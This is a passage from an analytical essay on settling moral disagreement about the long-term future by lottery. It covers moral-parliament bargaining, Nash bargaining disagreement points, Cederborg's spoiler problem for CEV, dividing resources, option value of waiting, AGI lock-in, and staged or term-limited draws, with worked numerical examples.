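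Newberry and Ord suggest that a parliament could settle on a middle option even when each extreme has a higher expected value. But the threat of a draw can't make delegates accept a compromise that is worse for them than the draw.

### Drawing a theory without bargaining

The sortition model of moral uncertainty uses a lottery without bargaining. As *What about integrating this into a Monte Carlo method?* describes it, a person assigns each theory a range between 0 and 100 in proportion to their credence in it, then follows the theory whose range contains a randomly drawn number. With 1% for Kantian ethics, 30.42% for average utilitarianism and 68.58% for total utilitarianism, a person who draws 31 follows average utilitarianism. They draw again when their credences change, or at fixed intervals such as every day. The model's proposer was not convinced by it and thought some form of maximizing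 expected value across theories would probably be better.

One advantage of the model is that it doesn't require comparing how much is at stake under different theories. But it violates dominance, the principle that one should not choose an option if another is better according to some theories and no worse according to any. Suppose one theory permits both telling a pointless lie and staying quiet, and every other theory forbids the lie. If the draw picks the first theory, the model allows the lie.

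Drawing a second theory to break the tie would solve this case, as random serial dictatorship does in voting, but it wouldn't help if the first theory drawn very slightly favoured the lie. A commenter on the sortition post imagines someone split evenly between average and total utilitarianism, with an option worth +5 by the first and −100 by the second, while doing nothing is worth 0 by both. Half the time, the draw selects that option, which is a small gain by one theory and disastrous by the other. In a parliament with several decisions to make, the average utilitarians could trade their votes on this one for something they cared about more.

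Repeated draws can also waste resources. Another commenter imagines two envelopes, one of which holds $10. You are 55% confident that the money is in the first, and you have 100 chances to pay $1 to switch. If you drew a fresh answer each time, you would switch about half the time and pay about $50 for a $10 prize. Sticking with either envelope, even the less likely one, would be better. One reply is that moral stakes change from one decision to the next, unlike the money in the envelope. But the example applies to a long project that each new winner would start over. A single endpoint draw avoids that waste, though it still ignores how much the losers care.

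### Making an agreement hold

Because the draw is strategyproof, delegates have an incentive to break the bargains they make. Suppose all 100 delegates in the running example have promised to vote for m. If one of A's delegates secretly votes for a, the chance of m drops to 99% and A's expected value rises from 0.700 to 0.703. Every delegate has the same incentive whatever the others do, and if they all act on it, the result is the plain lottery. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by breaking an agreement but all of them lose if everyone does.

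A whole group could also refuse to join. If A's and B's delegates vote for m while C's vote for c, C's expected value is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.70, compared with 0.6 if everyone votes for m. A and B get 0.525 each. That is less than the 0.7 they would get if everyone voted for m but more than a plain draw would give them, so C's delegates might expect the other two groups to vote for m anyway. Proportional chances voting rewards compromise only if the delegates have some way to enforce their deals.

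*Some chance for consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2010) presents a voting rule that itself enforces the bargain. Each voter secretly submits two ballots, one naming an option they would accept as a consensus and the other naming their favourite. If all the consensus ballots name the same option, it wins. Otherwise, the winner is the option named on a randomly drawn favourite ballot.

In one example, ten people are considering a motion. Six favour the status quo, four favour the motion, and all ten like an amended version almost as much as their favourite. If the status quo or the majority's choice wins when talks fail, the six can block the amendment and get exactly what they want. With a random ballot as the fallback, blocking gives them a 60% chance of the status quo and a 40% chance of the original motion. They would rather have the amendment for certain, and so would the other four.

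This rule removes the incentive to defect in the running example. If even one of A's supporters defected, the 40–35–25 lottery would replace m, and A's expected value would drop from 0.70 to 0.40. If C's supporters held out, they would get 0.25 instead of 0.70.

Heitzig and Simmons proved a more general result for cases where at least one option is better than the draw for somebody and no worse for anyone. In such cases, the only voting plans that no group of any size has reason to abandon are those that always lead to a consensus on options that nobody ranks below the draw. The result assumes that voters can talk beforehand and change their votes together. If several people expect the talks to fail and don't name the compromise, no one can bring it about by changing only their own vote, so a bad outcome may also persist.

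Unanimity is unrealistic when billions of people are in the pool, because one person who preferred the draw could prevent it. Heitzig and Simmons therefore describe a version in which voters state how much support a compromise must have before they will join it. Anyone outside the agreement keeps only their own share of the chances. In a second ten-person example, nine people cooperate and one refuses. Two compromises get chances of 60% and 30%, and the holdout's favourite gets 10%.

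Choosing a threshold brings back some of the earlier problem. If A's and B's supporters will go ahead with 75% support, C's supporters gain by staying out. If they insist on 100%, C's supporters have a reason to join, but one stubborn person can block the agreement.

The number of options also matters. Heitzig and Simmons ran simulations in which voters and options were points in space and voters preferred nearby options. In one set of runs with 1,000 voters, an average of 71% preferred the most widely acceptable compromise to a random ballot when there were three options, and 92% did when there were 24. A pool of endpoints might include far more than 24 possible futures. But the simulations assume that options can lie between people's ideals, and some moral disagreements may have no middle ground.

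### Bargaining over a lottery that never happens

Newberry and Ord add a last step that Bostrom had already called an "extra trick". The delegates negotiate and vote as if a lottery will follow, but the option with the most votes wins. This keeps the incentive to compromise without the risk that the draw will pick an option almost all delegates reject. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that members of a real parliament would eventually notice the deception, but they think an imaginary parliament can avoid this because its inventor can stipulate what the delegates believe.

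Letting delegates believe a lottery will decide, then choosing the option with the most votes, looks ad hoc. If a lottery is the right way to settle a disagreement, it is hard to see why one should not be held. If the option with the most votes should win, the delegates' false belief needs some justification beyond the convenient bargains it produces.

It also works badly when the delegates fail to agree. If a, b and c are the only options in the running example, a wins for certain with 40% of the votes, and the supporters of B and C lose the chance that a lottery would have given them. The result can be worse when most delegates agree on what to avoid. Suppose 30 delegates want an option that the other 70 consider terrible. The 70 are divided equally among seven acceptable options and care little which of them wins. They believe a lottery will decide, so they think a vote for any of the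 seven reduces the terrible option's chance equally, and they see no need to unite behind one. The terrible option then wins by 30 votes to 10, although a lottery would have given it only a 30% chance.

The trick wrongs nobody when the delegates are parts of one person's deliberation. If the delegates were real people, A's supporters would have accepted 0.7 instead of 1 to avoid a lottery that no one intended to hold. An AI could keep simulated delegates ignorant, but the people deciding whether to build it would know the rules.

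### What happens if talks fail

Parties to a negotiation judge every offer against the disagreement point, which is what they will get if there is no deal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, dropped the voting and studied this part of the problem directly. They used a weighted version of a standard solution by the mathematician John Nash, which selects the option with the highest value of

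(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^pₙ.

Here uᵢ is the option's value according to theory i, dᵢ is the disagreement point's value according to that theory, and pᵢ is the person's credence in the theory. An option is eligible only if no theory ranks it below the disagreement point, and lotteries between options count as options. Splitting a theory into two identical copies doesn't change the result, because the copies' exponents add up to the original exponent.

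The disagreement point is what would happen if two moral theories failed to reach a deal. Nothing in a person's mind determines it, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several possibilities. One gives each theory the worst result available by its own standard, another is the random draw, and a third is something outside the negotiation, such as doing nothing. They find none of these uniquely compelling.

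In the running example, all three disagreement points lead to m if m is available and doing nothing means the status quo s. If m is unavailable, the first two lead to the 40–35–25 lottery. With the status quo as the disagreement point, the odds become 38, 34.5 and 27.5 percent, because each side first gets the 0.1 it already has and the weights divide only the remaining 0.7.

The disagreement point can matter much more than this. Suppose one theory with 99% credence and another with 1% each value their own favourite at 1 and the other's at 0. If failure is worth 0 by both standards, the solution is a 99–1 lottery. If failure is instead worth −100 by the first theory's standard and still 0 by the second's, the solution gives the second theory its favourite outright. In this case, a formula by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt for when the less likely theory gets its way reduces to

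p₂ / p₁ > (what the first theory loses by conceding) / (what it loses if talks fail after all).

The left side is 1/99 and the right side is 1/100, so the condition holds. The first theory has nearly all the credence but a very weak bargaining position.

The result also depends on which decisions the parties negotiate together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory, under which the donation matters most, and in common-sense morality, under which not killing matters most. If she treats the choices separately, with each theory's worst result as the disagreement point, she should toss a coin for each one. If she treats them as a package, she should refuse to kill and give the money to reducing extinction risk,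 which is nearly ideal by both standards.

Newberry and Ord's parliament has the same problem. A single negotiation about everything allows the most trades, but it may be too complicated to work out. People drawing lots for the whole future would have strong reasons to negotiate a broad package first.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than maximizing expected value with a suitable way of comparing theories. One of their reasons applies directly to endpoint lotteries. Suppose James is unsure whether to give his charity budget to poor people or to animals, and the good he does is proportional to the amount he gives. The Nash solution may be to divide the money, but staking the entire budget on a coin toss whose odds match the split would count as equally good. People who want to split their donations would rarely be happy with the toss. Bargaining over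 expected values can prevent a loss in everyone's prospects, but it doesn't rule out a result in which somebody gets nothing.

### Spoilers

In the running example so far, the worst anyone could get was 0. A spoiler is a party whose sincere values favour outcomes that are terrible for the others. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg 2023) argues that even a tiny number of spoilers could ruin a parliamentary version of CEV. In this version, delegates representing billions of people negotiate as if a lottery will follow and vote once on what kind of AI to build next.

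Cederborg imagines a few fanatics who believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves to suffer as much as possible. Without a deal, their delegates will vote for the maximum punishment, because they believe that each vote gives it some chance. They would trade that small chance for a high probability of a lesser punishment. The other delegates also expect a lottery, so they will vote for the lesser punishment if they prefer it to a small chance of the maximum one.

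Yudkowsky accepted the argument in his 2023 note on Arbital. His version supposes that spoilers can use a given amount of resources to do 100 times as much harm as others could do good with it. If the spoilers are 1% of the population and everyone else would create an outcome worth +1 to the other 99%, the draw is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

to that 99%. They would be better off with a deal worth 0, in which the spoilers take every resource in the universe and merely agree not to harm anyone. A group with 1% of the votes could therefore take the whole future.

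Cederborg's conclusion is even bleaker, because the deal can be worth less than 0. If the maximum punishment is worth −10,000, the draw is worth −99.01, and the majority would accept a certain punishment worth −99 to avoid it. The only limit on the lesser punishment is that the AI must be able to think of something far worse. In one of his illustrations, the AI creates a thousand trillion minds that a particular heretic will care about as much as possible, and then tortures them.

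The calculation favours the draw by assuming that the 99% all want the same thing. If they were divided like A, B and C, a supporter of A would expect only 0.99 × 0.40 = 0.396 from the other possible winners, so the spoilers' outcome would have to be only about 40 times as bad as A's favourite is good.

Newberry and Ord's last step doesn't help. With 1% of the votes, the fanatics would never win a plurality, so the maximum punishment could not happen. The other delegates give in only because of the false belief that makes them compromise. Cederborg notes that without this belief the fanatics would lose their leverage, but any solid majority could then do whatever it liked to everyone else.

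The severity of the problem depends on how many spoilers there are and how bad an outcome can be. If spoilers make up a fraction p of the pool, the draw has negative value for the others once the bad outcome is more than (1 − p)/p times as bad as the good one is good. This threshold is 99 times if spoilers are 1% of the pool, and about a million times if they are one in a million. A commenter on Cederborg's post objects to relying on outcomes of unlimited badness. A limit would reduce the spoilers' leverage but would not remove it. If the good outcome were worth 1 and the worst −50, spoilers making up 1% of the pool would still reduce the value of the draw from 1 to 0.49.

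Idealized reflection might make most fanatics milder, but nobody can check this before choosing the procedure. A spoiler who still wants others to suffer after reflection is not bluffing, so a perfect reading of everyone's values would only confirm the threat.

### Limiting what spoilers can threaten

The alternatives to starting negotiations from a random draw also have problems. The table shows the same case, in which 1% are spoilers and the others value a good outcome at 1, a terrible one at −100 and the status quo at 0.1.

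| If talks fail | Value to the other 99% | What the spoilers can do |
|---|---|---|
| A random draw decides | −0.01 | Demand everything |
| Each side gets its worst available outcome | −100 | Demand everything |
| Each side gets resources in proportion to its numbers | −0.01 | Demand everything |
| The status quo continues | 0.1 | Block improvements |
| The majority decides | 1 | Nothing, but other minorities are powerless too |

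The third row starts from the model in *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022), which allocates resources to each moral theory in proportion to a person's credence in it. Dividing resources is usually gentler than a draw, but not in Yudkowsky's example, because the spoilers can do 100 times as much harm with their 1% as others can do good with the same amount. The division therefore needs rules about what people may do with their shares.

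Starting the bargaining from the status quo removes the threat of something worse. But spoilers who want the reverse of what others want will oppose every improvement, and a rule that requires everyone's consent lets them block it. Two ordinary people with opposite convictions can have the same effect. If one accepts only an AI that punishes heretics and the other accepts only an AI that doesn't, no AI is acceptable to both. Starting from the status quo also helps anyone who already likes things as they are, as Heitzig and Simmons's example shows.

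Another remedy is to remove intolerable options before any bargaining or draw. Heitzig and Simmons suggest a minimum level of support for options in the fallback lottery, much as Saunders does for lottery voting. A 5% threshold would exclude the fanatics but also a harmless religious community of the same size, and it would let through a cruel group with 6% support.

It makes more sense to count objections, for example by removing every option that at least 90% of people consider worse than the status quo. This would exclude the fanatics' favourite but keep a, b and c, which 60%, 65% and 75% of people rank below the status quo. Lowering the threshold to a simple majority would exclude all three. Even the 90% rule treats mild dislike the same as fear of torture, so it could eliminate a small group's harmless way of life because most people find it distasteful.

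A filter that accounted for severity would reduce the spoilers' leverage in proportion. If the worst remaining option were worth −10 to everyone else, a 1% chance of it would subtract 0.10 from the draw's value to them, leaving 0.89. But like the courts in Saunders's proposal, the filter would be useless if the winner could abolish it.

Cederborg proposes that the AI ignore any preference about a particular person, whom he calls Steve, unless it shows concern for Steve's well-being or Steve approves of counting it. The rule protects everyone in the pool in the same way. The fanatics' wish to hurt Steve then has no weight, so they can't threaten the maximum punishment or demand a lesser one in return for giving it up. The rule doesn't affect a lottery over impersonal questions, such as what to do with a distant galaxy.

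The proposal directly addresses the source of the problem, but its effect depends heavily on how one applies it. A fanatic might believe that suffering will save Steve's soul, which sounds like concern for his well-being. Better information could correct that belief if it is a factual mistake, but perhaps not if it reflects a different idea of what is good for a person. It is also unclear which preferences are about Steve. For example, a preference for damming a river may not mention him, but acting on it could flood his house.

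The commenter on Cederborg's post suggests a broader restriction, that no outcome may include someone who doesn't consent to being in it. Cederborg agrees that this would exclude some bad outcomes but doubts it would solve the problem.

Cederborg's own rule gives a say only to people in the pool. It would cover a plan to create and torture new minds to hurt Steve, because that preference is about him. But if a spoiler simply wanted to create minds that suffer, the rule would not apply, because the preference would not be about anyone in the pool and the victims would not exist in time to object.

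## Whether high stakes and irreversibility defeat the case for a draw

An obvious objection to an endpoint lottery is that the future matters too much to leave to chance, especially if nobody could undo the result. This objection combines five arguments that need different replies. First, luck can't even out over a single draw. Second, people might be able to divide the future instead of drawing for it. Third, they might learn something useful by waiting. Fourth, the draw might pick a disastrous endpoint. Fifth, the losers would have no appeal or compensation.

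### One draw or many

In the running example, B has a weight of 35%, so it has a 65% chance of getting nothing from a single draw for everything. If people instead split the future's resources into 100 equal parts and held an independent draw for each, B would win 35 parts on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.35 × 0.65), or about 4.8. It would have about a 97% chance of winning between 25 and 45 parts.

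If the draw won't be repeated, Saunders can't reassure an unlucky minority that it might win the next vote. But this can't be enough to make a lottery unfair. A patient who loses a draw for the only available kidney may not live to enter another, even if luck evens out across the hundreds of patients the hospital treats. If a single draw can be fair to someone who will die if they lose, an objector needs a further reason why it can't be fair to B's supporters.

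Repeating the draw also doesn't raise the average. If twice the resources are worth twice as much to B's supporters, B's expected value is 0.35 whether there is one draw or 100. They should prefer 100 draws only if 35 parts are worth more to them than 35% of what all 100 are worth. In that case, they would do slightly better to take 35 parts without any draws.

### Dividing the future

How well division compares with a draw depends on how value grows with resources. The table shows B's expected value under three assumptions, where controlling everything is worth 1.

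| What B gets | Value is the square root of the share | Value is proportional to the share | Value is 1 with at least half, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw for everything | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 100 draws for 1% each | 0.59 | 0.35 | about 0.001 |
| A certain 35% share | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0 |

Most ordinary human aims resemble the first column. A community could live very well on a tiny part of one galaxy, and a second galaxy would add little. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible is closer to the second column, because twice the resources would support about twice as many lives. The third column fits projects that fail below a certain size. A more extreme version of that column fits values about the world as a whole, because someone who wants a practice to exist nowhere may get little satisfaction from banning it in 35% of the galaxies.

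Some endpoints may do better with a certain share and others with a draw, which makes a mixed solution possible. Suppose C's value is the square root of its share of the resources, while A and B each need at least half of the resources. If C takes a certain quarter, and A and B draw for the other three quarters at odds of 40 to 35, C gets a value of 0.5, compared with an expected value of 0.25 from a draw for everything. A's chance of getting what it needs rises from 40% to 53%, and B's from 35% to 47%. All three do better because only the endpoints that benefit from a gamble take part in it.

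Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, defend a version of division for one person who is unsure which moral theory is true. In their example, Jane wants to give away her fortune. She should buy deworming pills for distant children according to one theory, and support local soup kitchens according to another. They think she should split the money in proportion to her credence in each theory, and note that some philanthropists appear to give away billions of dollars this way.

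They also show where a simple split fails. Some acts can't be divided, such as pushing a man in front of a trolley. In another case, a flood threatens giraffes in one mineshaft and canaries in another, and using half the bricks on each shaft would save none of the animals. Shares can also cancel out. If one theory favours more births and the other fewer, Jane achieves nothing by either standard when she splits her money equally between a fertility charity and a contraception charity.

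To solve this, Kaczmarek and colleagues treat each theory as the owner of its share and let the owners make contracts. In their figures, splitting the money between fertility and contraception is worth 0 to both theories, while spending it all on malaria nets is worth 3 to both, so the owners agree on nets. A coin toss between fertility and contraception would also have an expected value of 0 for both, because each theory values its favourite charity at 10 and the other at −10.

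If the resources are indivisible, one proposal is to give each theory a lottery ticket and let the theories make contracts before the draw. In the mineshaft case, one theory counts all animals equally and the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. A toss between saving the giraffes and saving the canaries has an expected value of 15 by the first theory and 7.5 by the second. Leaving both shafts open saves some of each and is worth 16 by the first theory and 8 by the second, so it is better than the toss by both theories. A draw therefore takes place only if the resources can't be divided and the theories can't find a contract that beats the draw.

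Division can also give people more than their proportional share of value. *Gains from trade through compromise* describes animal welfarists and deep ecologists who would each expect 50 units of value from an even contest for total control. If they instead agree to reduce wild-animal suffering in the ways that least harm what the ecologists value, each side can get 60 for certain. Such gains are likely whenever two sets of values are not exact opposites.

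*Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (John, 2025) recommends that advanced AI serve a process that responds to every person's whole set of values. Even a very unusual value would then have some place in the future. John adds that a few things may be vastly more valuable than everything else, and that if everyone has a say, the future will probably contain some of them.

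The last point is a weaker argument against a draw than it looks. Suppose only C cares about the thing that matters most. Giving C a guaranteed quarter of the resources produces, on average, as much of that thing as giving C a 25% chance of all of them. Dividing the resources makes it much more likely that some of the thing will exist, but rules out C winning the draw and producing four times as much. Someone who values the thing in proportion to its quantity has no reason to prefer either option.

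The value of a share also depends on what its owners are allowed to do with it. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that a powerful majority could ban the best goods, and compares this to the criminalization of MDMA in most rich countries. If A's supporters could veto whatever B's supporters most wanted to do with their 35%, B's supporters might do better under a draw.

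### The value of waiting

Economists thinking about nature conservation developed a theory of when to delay an irreversible choice. Sunstein's *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) recounts an influential example by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher from 1974. Officials must decide whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to clear-cutting, and they don't yet know what the forest is worth. Because logging now would rule out preservation later, while preserving the forest now would leave both choices open, it is worth paying something to wait for the missing information. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year.

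OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of a forest over two periods. If the forest turns out to be very valuable, preserving it in both periods yields 320, and clearing it in the second yields 140. If it is worth much less, preserving it yields 60, and clearing it in the second period still yields 140. People who wait until they know the forest's value can choose the better option and get 320 or 140, while those who commit to permanent preservation now may get only 60. Quasi-option value is the expected gain from being able to choose after learning more.

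In the running example, suppose nobody has thought of the compromise m yet. Drawing now has a weighted total value of 0.345. Waiting costs 0.05 and brings a 50% chance of finding m, which is worth 0.675. If the search fails, people hold the draw anyway. The value of waiting is

0.5 × 0.675 + 0.5 × 0.345 − 0.05 = 0.46.

Waiting also raises expected value by each endpoint's own standard, if the loss from waiting is the same 0.05 for each. Expected value rises from 0.40 to 0.50 for A, from 0.35 to 0.475 for B, and from 0.25 to 0.375 for C. Waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance of finding m is above about 15% (the 0.05 lost by waiting divided by the 0.33 that m would add).

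This also shows when to stop searching. Suppose the first round has a 50% chance of success, and the chance halves after every failure. A second round, with a 25% chance, is still worth doing. A third, at 12.5%, is not, so people who have failed twice should hold the draw. The argument for waiting therefore shows only that people shouldn't draw too early.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, explain that Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result holds for all-or-nothing choices even when waiting has disadvantages, and show that it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. A draw for the whole future is an all-or-nothing choice, so even people who are happy to gamble have a reason to wait if they expect to learn something. The result is less general when people can decide how much to commit. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*,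 it can fail if people are very unwilling to shift benefits from one period to another.

The hardest condition to meet may be that there is something to learn. The OECD stresses that delay gains nothing if more information can't resolve the uncertainty. If A, B and C differ because of free parameters in their values, no discovery will show that one of them is correct. But people could still discover a better compromise, a way to divide something that seemed indivisible, or a harmful side effect of a plan. If they have already looked hard for all of these and found nothing, waiting longer only postpones the draw.

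Studies of actual decisions suggest that the value of waiting varies a great deal. The OECD describes a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. To decide immediately instead of spending a year learning more, they implicitly wanted compensation of over 75% of what they would pay for the clean-up. A study of Costa Rican forests found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that this mattered much less than getting the ordinary estimates of the forests' value right. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986), McDonald and Siegel calculated that under reasonable assumptions a firm should wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost.

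These figures don't carry over directly to endpoints, which have no market price or agreed common scale. But the Costa Rican result still suggests that a precise estimate of the value of delay would be of little use if people had badly misjudged how much is at stake in each endpoint.

### The chance of a disaster

Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a standard puzzle about reckless choices. A flood threatens 100 miners, who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and you think the two are equally likely. If you block the right shaft, everyone lives; if you block the wrong one, everyone dies; and if you block neither, ten miners die. You know that blocking neither is not the best option, but trying for the best option would be reckless.

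An endpoint lottery looks similarly reckless when m is available, because m avoids a terrible loss, even though it isn't the best option by any endpoint's standard. This conclusion doesn't require risk aversion. Blocking a shaft at random kills 50 people on average, compared with ten for doing nothing, and the lottery has a lower expected value than m by every endpoint's standard.

The same is true if one endpoint is much worse for the others than the status quo, even if it is less extreme than a spoiler's. So far, c has been worth 0 to A and B. If it were worth −2 to both, A's expected value from the lottery would be 0.40 − 0.25 × 2 = −0.10, and B's would be −0.15. Both would prefer the status quo at 0.1. B would prefer it if c were worth less than −1, and A if c were worth less than −1.2.

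Risk aversion matters when these averages still favour the draw, but it is easy to count twice. If the values are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, they already reflect people's attitudes to gambles over outcomes. If people dislike gambling with resources because the first few galaxies matter more than the last few, the square-root column already includes that effect.

Some people think caution can reasonably go further than this. A simple way to model this is to count a chance p of a good result as p². A 40% chance of a result worth 1 then counts as 0.16, a 35% chance as about 0.12 and a 25% chance as about 0.06. A and B would still prefer the draw to a guaranteed status quo worth 0.1, but C would refuse the draw. A cautious minority could therefore reject a lottery that gives it exactly its proportional chance.

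A defender of the lottery can reply that other procedures may also pick a disastrous endpoint. If one of the three endpoints is disastrous and each is equally likely to be that one, adopting A without a draw has a one-in-three chance of disaster, and so does the lottery, whatever the weights. The lottery is riskier only if people have evidence that the less popular endpoints are more dangerous.

Dividing the resources would certainly give the disastrous endpoint a share, between 25% and 40% in this case. This may be better than risking its total control, if the other endpoints can prevent it from doing harm or if the harm is much worse on a large scale. But if any amount of the harm would be intolerable, division guarantees an intolerable outcome that a draw would probably avoid. People can exclude such outcomes from the start, as Saunders's courts would, only if they can recognize them beforehand.

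A draw offers some protection against extravagant claims. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor who is nearly certain that the best charity is one that saves children from malaria. Another charity claims to save souls from eternal damnation, but the donor has almost no faith in the religion behind it. If the donor maximizes expected value across theories, even a tiny credence in damnation may determine the choice, because the stakes are so large. In a lottery, the religion's chance of being picked depends only on its weight, so exaggerating the stakes does not increase that chance.

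The same feature makes the draw insensitive to stakes when they are real. In the trolley case, someone has 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing a man to his death to save two others, and 90% credence in one that forbids it. Under a draw, they would kill the man one time in ten. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". The three therefore offer a second version of their theory, which chooses the option most likely to win the draw, as the last step of Newberry and Ord's parliament does. In the trolley case, that option is not to push the man.

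### No appeal and no compensation

Losing a struggle for power has rarely been final. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Rulers die, their successors disagree with them, and soldiers change sides. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that advanced AI could remove most of these causes of change. Their argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

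With AGI, an institution could store its values in digital minds instead of a written constitution. It could keep copies in many places and use error correction to prevent the data from decaying. When a new question arose, it could start a fresh copy of the original mind and ask for a ruling. To guard against errors, it could present the evidence to several copies in different orders and compare their answers. AI systems could also replace the officials and soldiers on whom rulers now depend, and watch for anyone building a rival power.

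*AGI and Lock-in* concludes that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for millions and perhaps trillions of years. Its authors are fairly confident that the institution could preserve information and resist outside threats, but less sure that anyone could align AI systems with the intended values and keep those values from drifting. They claim that lock-in would be feasible but leave open how likely it is.

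Lock-in would obviously harm the losers of an endpoint lottery, but it could also harm the winners. An institution that feared any change in its values could stop people from investigating new philosophical ideas. If the idealization contained a mistake, A's supporters might then be stuck with a version of A they would have rejected after another year of thought.

The technology could protect losers as well. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that groups with different values could jointly design AI systems to represent a compromise, and give those systems the power to enforce it. A promise to compensate the losers would then not depend on the winner's goodwill. The parties could make the promise before the draw, when none of them knew who would owe the compensation.

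For example, suppose they agree that the winner will keep 70% of the resources and each loser will get 15%. If value is the square root of the share, everyone has a reason to sign, because A's expected value rises from 0.40 to 0.57, B's from 0.35 to 0.54, and C's from 0.25 to 0.50. But if value is proportional to the share, A's expected value falls to 0.37 and B's to about 0.34, so only C would want this agreement. Compensation is easiest to arrange when people value the first resources they get much more than the rest.

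Compensation in resources would not satisfy everyone. Sunstein distinguishes irreversible losses that are simply large from losses of something unique, such as a species. People don't regard the unique thing as equivalent to any sum of money. B's supporters may feel the same way about a sacred place that A plans to destroy. An agreement could protect such things by putting them outside the winner's control.

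Unlike compensation, an appeal lets people correct a mistake. The losers can't reasonably demand a new draw just because they lost, for the reasons Machina gave. They could reasonably demand one if someone had rigged the device, left people out of the pool or misread the values of the person it picked. A lottery whose winner takes control immediately leaves no time for such complaints. A waiting period between the draw and the transfer of power would help, though the likely winner would have a strong incentive to end it early.

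### Other choices can be irreversible too

Sunstein points out that in one sense every loss is irreversible, because time runs in only one direction. If a government delays drilling for oil by five years, nobody can ever use that oil during those years. People who worry about irreversibility usually mean large, lasting changes, but every available choice can cause them. Cutting carbon emissions may lead a country to build nuclear plants, which carry permanent risks, and it can't recover the money it spends. Sunstein concludes that waiting to learn more makes sense only if little is lost in the meantime.

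Delaying an endpoint lottery could be risky because other people may not wait. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* says that nearly all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, and that how people allocate them could have very lasting effects. Even within the solar system, a country or company with a temporary technological lead could claim resources that make its lead permanent. By capturing more of the sun's output, it could get about a billion times as much energy as Earth receives from sunlight.

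Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* (2025) lists several other developments that could make the effects of early events persist, including immortal people and a global concentration of power. It also considers the possibility that star systems are much easier to defend than to attack. Their first owners could then keep them indefinitely, and even if they traded some away, the final distribution would depend heavily on the initial one.

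Postponing the draw without restraining anyone would then in effect give the future to whoever moves fastest. To keep the choice open, people would need an institution strong enough to prevent early claims, and they would have to trust it not to keep power for itself. *AGI and Lock-in* describes the general idea of an institution that only a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection, could alter. Building one would be a major and possibly irreversible decision that people would have to make before they knew the results of the reflection.

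Letting the largest group decide also creates losers. If that group adopted A and locked it in, the 60% who support B and C would get the same outcome as if A had won the lottery, but without having had a chance of winning. Inaction can be just as permanent, and a permanent status quo is worth less than the lottery by every endpoint's standard. Irreversibility is a reason to prefer an option that people can revise later. If all the options are permanent, it doesn't favour any of them, and people have to compare the options on fairness and results.

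### Smaller and temporary draws

A draw can decide only part of the allocation. Suppose the three endpoints split two thirds of the resources by weight, and a 40–35–25 draw decides which one gets the last third. B is then certain of about 23% and has a 35% chance of about 57%. If value is the square root of the share, this is worth 0.58 to B, almost as much as the 0.59 from a certain 35% share. If B needs at least half of the resources to achieve anything, it has the same 35% chance of success as in a draw for everything. A and C would also have at least half if they won.

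This is a good arrangement when nobody knows which column of the earlier table is right. Drawing lots for a third of the resources loses very little if division is best, and preserves everyone's chance at a majority if some projects need one. But the winner ends up with between 50% and 60% of everything, which might be enough to take the rest by force. The arrangement is much safer if star systems are easy to defend, or if an institution that none of the parties controls can protect the smaller shares.

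People could also hold the draw in stages, starting with a small part of the resources, and learn from what the first winner does. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. Waiting may not reveal how an endpoint works in practice, so people may learn more from a small trial. If harm is proportional to resources, a disastrous winner of the first 5% would do only a twentieth of the damage it could do with all of them. But a trial is useful only if people can stop the later stages, and harms such as a dangerous self-replicating technology might not stay within the 5%.

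Limited terms divide power over time instead of space, and many institutions that fill offices by lot have used them. If the future were divided into 20 equal terms, A could have eight, B seven and C five, with a lottery to decide only the order. Everyone would get their proportional share, and luck would matter only if some positions in the order were better than others.

The early positions might be much better than later ones. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how a ruling group could make itself secure for a few decades, use those decades to become secure for a few centuries, and so on. *Persistent Path-Dependence* uses the phrase "lock-in escape velocity" in arguing that early events are especially likely to have lasting effects. A group that held the first term would have the motive and opportunity to try this, so something stronger than the group would have to enforce the end of its term.

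Even if every group left on time, terms would favour values that call for irreversible changes. Suppose B wants to keep a galaxy wild and A wants to fill it with happy minds, which would destroy the wilderness for good. With a fresh draw each term, the galaxy stays wild only as long as A never wins. The chance that it is still wild is 60% after one term, 8% after five and less than 1% after ten. B would do better with a single draw for permanent control, which it has a 35% chance of winning. A ban on irreversible changes would protect the wilderness, but A would then get nothing lasting from its terms.

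Dividing space avoids this conflict, because A can fill its own galaxies while B leaves its own alone. People could use a lottery to decide which galaxies each side gets, and the loser would still have a full share.

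## Experiments and surveys on whether people accept lotteries

An agreement to draw lots does little good if the losers, or the officials who run the draw, refuse to honor it. Psychologists and economists have tested how people react to lotteries, but most of their studies used students as participants and involved either small prizes or imaginary patients.

### Coin tosses for patients

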